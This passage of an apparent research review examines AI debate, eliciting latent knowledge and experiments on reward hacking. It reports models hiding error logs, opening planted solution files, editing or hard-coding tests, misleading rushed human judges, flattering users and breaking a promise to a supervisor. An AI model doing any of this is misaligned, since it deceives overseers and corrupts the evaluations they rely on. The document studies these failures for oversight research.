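Checking every subclaim at all three levels would take about 970,000 human judgments. With 66 supportive studies, 300 debates have a more than 99 percent chance of catching the lie, and each debate ends with one human judgment.

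This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if people take part only by answering questions. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and the final questions are all different, any judge needs on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> answers to be reliably right, even with help from an honest Bob.

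A sensitive argument therefore takes a lot of work to check, no matter who makes it. Alice's argument about the prime number has a sensitivity of 10 when she splits the range into ten parts, because a factor in any part would refute it. If the limit is 4, she loses at once. But a correct mathematical proof can be just as sensitive, since one wrong step would invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical claims in Lean, the proof-checking language, and debate only the rest.

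Many research proposals have the same weakness. If a proposal fails when any one of its 50 assumptions is false, its sensitivity is 50, and a debate with two such levels catches a single false assumption only once in 2,500 tries. An honest AI could lower the sensitivity by finding several independent reasons to expect the proposal to work, but finding them adds to *H*.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when a debate ends in the right verdict, the debaters can still choose what else the judge learns from it.

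### Judges who make systematic errors

The debate theorems assume that the judge answers the final small questions correctly, or at worst with random errors. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because one agrees with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may need a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't to refute it. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to better ones, and training people to judge, but using several judges doesn't help if they all share the false belief.

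Other failures come from the way a judge follows the debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a judge who sides with whoever spoke last, so the verdict depends on when the debate stops. One such judge ignores the fact that the debaters chose which evidence to present, and swings from near certainty on one side to near certainty on the other in every round. A liar can also stall with little effort until the judge runs out of patience and falls back on a first impression, and the honest debater can't prevent this by being right.

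Debate may also need a judge who is already fairly capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews experiments in which a weaker language model judged debates between stronger ones. Debate did not do significantly better than asking the weaker model the question directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In another experiment, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percent.

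*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) separates two questions. The first is whether a very long procedure that consults people at every step where it needs their judgment would give a safe result, given the mistakes people make. The second is whether training AI systems to debate produces that same result with far fewer human judgments. The debate theorems concern the second question. Irving warns that systematic bias can spoil the procedure's result even before debate is used, and gives the example of safety research, where people "love to be optimistic" that new schemes might work. In reply, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide how much error to allow for.

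The example of the 99 studies gives an idea of how many of the judge's errors a stable argument can tolerate. Suppose the judge misses a statistical flaw and so misjudges ten of the studies. A liar who claims 66 supportive studies needs 17 false answers, and if the ten are among them, Bob's random pick exposes her only 7 times in 66. An honest Alice with 66 supportive studies could lose 10 times in 66 if the judge wrongly rejects ten of hers, so the liar would do better. Honesty is certain to do better only if the judge misjudges at most eight of the 99 studies.

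Eight random mistakes by the judge are unlikely to be the ones a dishonest debater needs, but an optimizer can search for the judge's blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators overseeing more capable models can make systematic errors because of their biases.

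Evidence that depends on a common source makes this worse. A forum post with the same title, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, objects that debate has no good way of combining correlated evidence. If 40 of the 66 studies use the same faulty data, missing that one flaw is enough for the judge to approve all 40. Bob can explain the flaw, but that won't win him the debate if the judge doesn't believe him.

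## AI systems trained to win approval

An evaluator's blind spots matter only if something leads the AI to use them, as training that rewards approval might. Premise 1 is that the optimizer keeps outputs because the evaluator accepts them, and premise 4 is that it settles on whichever accepted outputs take the least computation to find. Most of the theorems so far assume this kind of optimizer. Experiments can help determine whether training produces one.

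### Stating the facts or predicting what people will believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault with a camera. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the camera's view and a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show afterward. People watch the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they like best. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations to predict the video so accurately, but nobody can see the swap in the video.

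Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can label the right answers only in cases they understand. At least two very different reporters would do well on those cases:

- The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's calculations stands for the diamond's location and puts it into words.
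- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

If the AI swaps the diamond without leaving a visible trace, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there. In training, though, the two score the same as long as every label is correct. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

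When the scores tie, a designer could try to favor honesty by penalizing computation. Here *H*, the effort of honest success, is the computation the translator needs, and *M*, the effort of manipulation, is the computation the simulator needs. The translator has an obvious advantage because it can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question.

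But looking things up takes more computation as the predictor gets more detailed. If the predictor tracks atoms, the translator has to turn the positions of a vast number of atoms into "diamond" and "room". The simulator's work needn't grow, because it depends mainly on how people think. Suppose that simulating a person takes a billion steps, and that the translator has to read one in every thousand of the predictor's variables. With 10 billion variables, the translator needs 10 million steps, a hundredth of what the simulator needs, so a penalty on computation selects the honest reporter. With 10<sup>13</sup> variables, the translator needs 10 billion steps, ten times as many as the simulator, so the same penalty selects the dishonest reporter.

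A penalty on the reporter's complexity has the same weakness, because a description of how to translate from atoms to diamonds can be longer than a description of how a person thinks.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing the reporter for reading calculations that the predictor makes late. This should count against the simulator, which needs the predicted video, because the predictor computes the video last. But suppose a robber rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, while the theft is still undecided. A reporter that predicts only what people will believe therefore stops reading earlier than one that reports what happens to the diamond.

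Better labels can make the simulator's task harder. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong. A reporter that checks all 100 gets it right but needs more computation, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.

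Another idea is to compare the reporter's answers across many situations, since false answers may contradict each other. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some consistent false story always exists, and that with a large enough predictor, finding it takes less computation than translating. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and think that some consistency check might give honesty a large computational advantage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A dishonest reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, this strategy does too.

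These are all worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible way it could fail, and they don't estimate how often real networks would fail that way. The examples do show that there is no general law about whether honest or dishonest reporting takes less computation.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what reinforcement learning from human feedback produces when evaluators see only part of what an AI did, much as the vault's owner sees only a video of the vault.

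A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Let *J*(*π*) be the average true value of what happens under policy *π*, and let *J*<sub>obs</sub>(*π*) be the average value the evaluator believes it has after seeing her part of the record. With unlimited feedback, standard training finds a policy that maximizes *J*<sub>obs</sub>. Let *E*<sup>+</sup>(*π*) be the average amount by which she overestimates the value, counting zero when she doesn't, and *E*<sup>−</sup>(*π*) the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

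*J*<sub>obs</sub>(*π*) − *J*(*π*) = *E*<sup>+</sup>(*π*) − *E*<sup>−</sup>(*π*).

The theorem compares a policy that is best according to *J*<sub>obs</sub> but not according to *J* with one that is best according to *J* but not according to *J*<sub>obs</sub>. It assumes that what she sees depends on what happened without any randomness. The trained policy then has at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation*: she overestimates it more than she would the truly best policy, and it looks better to her.
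- *Overjustification*: she underestimates it less than she would the truly best policy, and it is actually worse.

This is because the trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be wider than it is for the best policy. By the equation, that gap can widen only if *E*<sup>+</sup> rises or *E*<sup>−</sup> falls.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program. The evaluator sees only a log. The driver alone is worth 1 to her and both programs together are worth 11. If the second installation fails, the result is worth −4, and if the agent also hides the error message, it is worth *r* less than that. A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. Suppose that the second installation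 works half the time and that *r* is 5:

| What the agent does | True average value | As it looks if she puts a 20% chance on a hidden failure | As it looks at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs only the driver | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Tries both and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries both and hides errors | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Training selects the agent that hides its errors when her suspicion is 20 percent, and the honest agent when it is 60 percent. The selection switches at 5/(5 + *r*), which is 50 percent here. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this example, the behavior changed exactly where the formula predicts.

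If the evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, *J*<sub>obs</sub> would equal *J* and nothing would go wrong. Similarly, the judge in Bayesian persuasion is right on average because she knows how the prosecutor picks his tests. But an agent's policy changes throughout training, and few evaluators could track the changes.

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help, because the agent may then waste effort proving that it did the work. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who worked on the theorem, illustrates both faults with his childhood chores. He calls it deceptive inflation when he swept dirt under the couch, and overjustification when he carried the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents would look up from the television and see him cleaning. Emmons stresses that neither definition requires the agent to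 understand the evaluator, since it can arrive at either behavior by trial and error.

Computation doesn't appear in the theorem, and in the example, hiding an error takes about as little work as logging it. The agent hides errors because that earns a higher grade. An optimizer can therefore end up manipulating its evaluator even when premise 3, that bad accepted outputs take less computation to find than good ones, is false. It needs only enough computation to find both kinds of output and an evaluator who prefers the bad one.

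One possible remedy is to give the training procedure information about what the evaluator believes when she sees a given record. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where ordinary training went wrong, and it produced the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices fit more than one set of values, so knowing her beliefs wasn't enough to determine what she wanted. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea, but acknowledges that nobody can model a person's beliefs precisely or even list the features of a situation that she pays attention to.

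### What a trained system looks for

The theorem describes a policy that maximizes its grade. The AI researcher Alex Turner objects that training need not produce a system that searches for whatever its grader would rate highest. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, so the trained system may habitually do good work without optimizing for its grade.

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about doing what she would *rate* as hard work, and the other cares about working hard. At first nobody could tell them apart. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and she unknowingly gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve him. The child who cares about ratings eventually notices this and starts spending time near the gym. As he gets smarter, he finds bigger errors in her judgment, until his plans have nothing to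 do with schoolwork. The other child would have no reason to exploit these errors even if he discovered them.

Turner agrees that AI systems often exploit badly written tests, but objects to treating this as proof that they want reward for its own sake. An Anthropic experiment led a model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Since 2022, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely, partly because language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning starts.

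Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves exactly like one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues told the two apart by training two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of Python code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers a different style. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often they used the first style. If the first copy uses it 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points toward the style the model believes graders reward.

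Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the invented documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, the gap stayed small. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended more on what it had learned about the grader. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. Whether it kept the promise varied with its belief about whether graders reward honesty or finished jobs.

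To check the method, they measured the grader gap of a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is the best evidence so far that training can produce something like the child who cares about ratings. It doesn't refute Turner, since Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that seeks approval as a means to some other end. It also isn't evidence for or against premise 4, because one style of Python takes about as much computation as another, so the model wasn't choosing an option that required less computation.

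Turner's objection also does not apply to the training procedure, which reinforces any behavior that gets a high grade, regardless of what the system was looking for. But training can reinforce only what the system tries. As with random drafts, honest successes become rarer on harder tasks while a trick may work as often as before, so the trick makes up a larger share of what training reinforces. If premise 4 works this way in practice, cheating should become more common as tasks get harder.

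### Cheating on programmed evaluators

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tests for this pattern in models that have finished training. It adds a folder of files to simple text games and plants ways to cheat there, so that a program can record for certain whether a model uses one. Five language models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with ten games for each combination. In every game, they could cheat by opening a file that contained the solution or by exploiting a bug in the game's code. For most models and games, cheating became steadily more frequent as difficulty increased.

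In the Tower of Hanoi, moving a tower of three disks takes at least 7 moves and moving a tower of seven takes at least 127, while opening the solution file takes the same few commands either way. Adding disks therefore raises *H* without changing *M*, and models cheat more, as premise 4 predicts. But harder games also lower a model's chance of winning honestly, so a model that cheats to save effort would produce the same results as one that cheats only when it expects to lose.

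Cheating rates also depend on a model's willingness to cheat, not just on how much computation cheating takes. In a larger comparison of 12 models, grok-4.1-fast opened a hidden solution file in 56 percent of its runs and gpt-5.4 never did. Reading the file took the same effort for both, and gpt-5.4 had plenty to gain from it, because it failed to win 40 percent of those games. It may never have looked for the file, or it may have treated cheating as unacceptable. Instructions that forbade cheating made every tested model cheat less, though they didn't make cheating harder. A low rate of cheating is therefore no evidence that cheating takes a lot of computation, and a high rate is only weak evidence that it takes little.

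In a further test, three models played Wordle in runs of ten games and could remember earlier games in the run. They often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. This could be because the trick takes some effort to discover and almost none to reuse, or because the models lose their reluctance after cheating once.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) made honest success much harder still, partly by accident. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained most of the tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit any of the files. The agent could cheat by changing the tests or by *hard-coding*, which means writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers.

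Nine of the problems turned out to be faulty. Some had several correct answers, of which the tests accepted only one, and some had tests that broke the problem's own rules. For a few, the accepted answer was completely arbitrary, so a program that solved the problem correctly would almost certainly fail. The three agents in the main comparison ran on models from 2025:

| Agent | Cheated on the 145 sound problems | Cheated on the 9 faulty problems |
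|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | 1 | 4 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 3 | 3 |
| Google's Gemini CLI | 1 | 2 |

Together they cheated in about 1 percent of attempts at sound problems and in a third of attempts at faulty ones. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. This result also qualifies the earlier point that rejecting good work does little harm, because an evaluator that rejects correct answers pushes an agent toward incorrect answers when the agent can look for other ways to pass.

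Even so, the agents usually didn't cheat where honest work was nearly hopeless. In 10 of the 27 attempts at faulty problems, they submitted an honest program that failed. On the sound problems, Claude Code's cheating wasn't enough to pass, because it hard-coded only a few of the tests each time. Gabor and colleagues also admit that it is often unclear what counts as cheating on the faulty problems, since an agent that prints the one answer the tests accept is in a sense doing what the tests require.

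Gabor and colleagues also tested ten models in a common setup. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less, as one would expect if cheating depends on how hard the honest route is for a particular model. The researchers warn that these models may have shifted their cheating to problems harder than those in the benchmark.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers who saw only the final code and scores missed 33 of 505 confirmed cases of cheating.

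### Measuring the effort of cheating

None of these experiments counts the computation that an agent spends on cheating. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* comes closest. Its measure of how much reasoning a model needs has four steps:

1. Let the model write out its reasoning and its answer.
2. Cut the reasoning off at various points, such as after the first 10 percent.
3. Make the model answer immediately at each cut, several times over, and record the average reward.
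4. Plot reward against the share of reasoning used, and take the area under the curve.

A model that can earn the reward after 10 percent of its reasoning scores about 0.9, and one that needs 90 percent scores about 0.1. Reasoning length would be a poor substitute for this score, because a model that copies an answer can still write pages of plausible algebra around it.

The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves. In some math problems, the correct answer appeared at the top, disguised as an identification number. In other runs, the grader accepted any negative number, and in one coding setup it accepted any program that contained the word "else". They trained one set of models with these shortcuts and another set without them. The scores of models that learned to cheat rose sharply, while those of the others stayed flat. In the "else" setup, the smallest model stopped writing out its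 reasoning, so there was no reasoning to cut short.

The measure detected cheating that a much larger model missed when reading the same reasoning. On math problems with disguised answers, the measure had an F1 score near 1, compared with about 0.7 for the larger model. A score of 1 means detecting every cheat with no false alarms. On coding problems, the measure scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored less than 0.1.

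These results show that *M* can be a small fraction of *H* once a model has learned a shortcut. They don't count the training needed to learn the shortcut, and a printed answer or an "else" should be easy to exploit anyway. The method assumes that cheating takes less reasoning than honest work, so it can't be used to measure how often that is true of shortcuts that nobody planted. The Go experiments are still better evidence for a comparison that includes the computation spent on finding an exploit, although their honest alternative was only a stand-in.

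### Misleading human judges

A person who grades answers has limited time and attention rather than a planted loophole. In the best-known experiment on whether training exploits these limits, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers, then had people judge the models' work from before and after training.

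In one task, the models answered a question about a long passage and argued for their answer. Judges had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, so the judges had to rely heavily on the argument. In the other task, the models wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The models were trained on substitutes for the judges' verdicts. For the passages, the reward came from other models that imitated human ratings. For the programs, it came from passing the two easiest of about 34 tests, because a pilot study had found that people tend to check programs with two or three simple tests.

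In one version of the passage task, judges' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points after training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, Wen and colleagues found that judges accepted 47 percent of the wrong answers before training and 70 percent afterward. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and correctness hardly changed. Judges reported that the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

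In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of this result. The bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and because they reran only one of the settings, the effect could still exist in the others. But the original figures can no longer be used to measure it, or as evidence that small models learn persuasion more easily than the task when judges are this rushed.

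Recent work on human judges has been more theoretical. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which people's preferences tilt the reward toward uncritical agreement and the model learns to agree more. Sycophancy is probably the clearest case of manipulation that takes less computation than honest work. A model only has to read an opinion to agree with it, while checking whether the opinion is right may take hours of research. But sycophancy fails with any judge who knows the answer or prefers to be corrected.

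Research proposals are harder for the judge to assess, because there is often no known answer to compare them with. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research. Given 92 pairs of proposals, the best model preferred the same one as the experts 60 percent of the time. *TASTE* estimates that people would do so 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

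*TASTE* measures how much a manipulator would gain before making any effort, not *M*. Its labels are expert opinions about which proposal is better, and it doesn't test proposals written to mislead. In four comparisons out of ten, a training procedure that used the 60 percent judge would reward the proposal that experts consider worse. If those mistakes fell evenly across the pairs, someone submitting worse proposals would need two and a half tries on average to win a comparison, without knowing anything about the judge.
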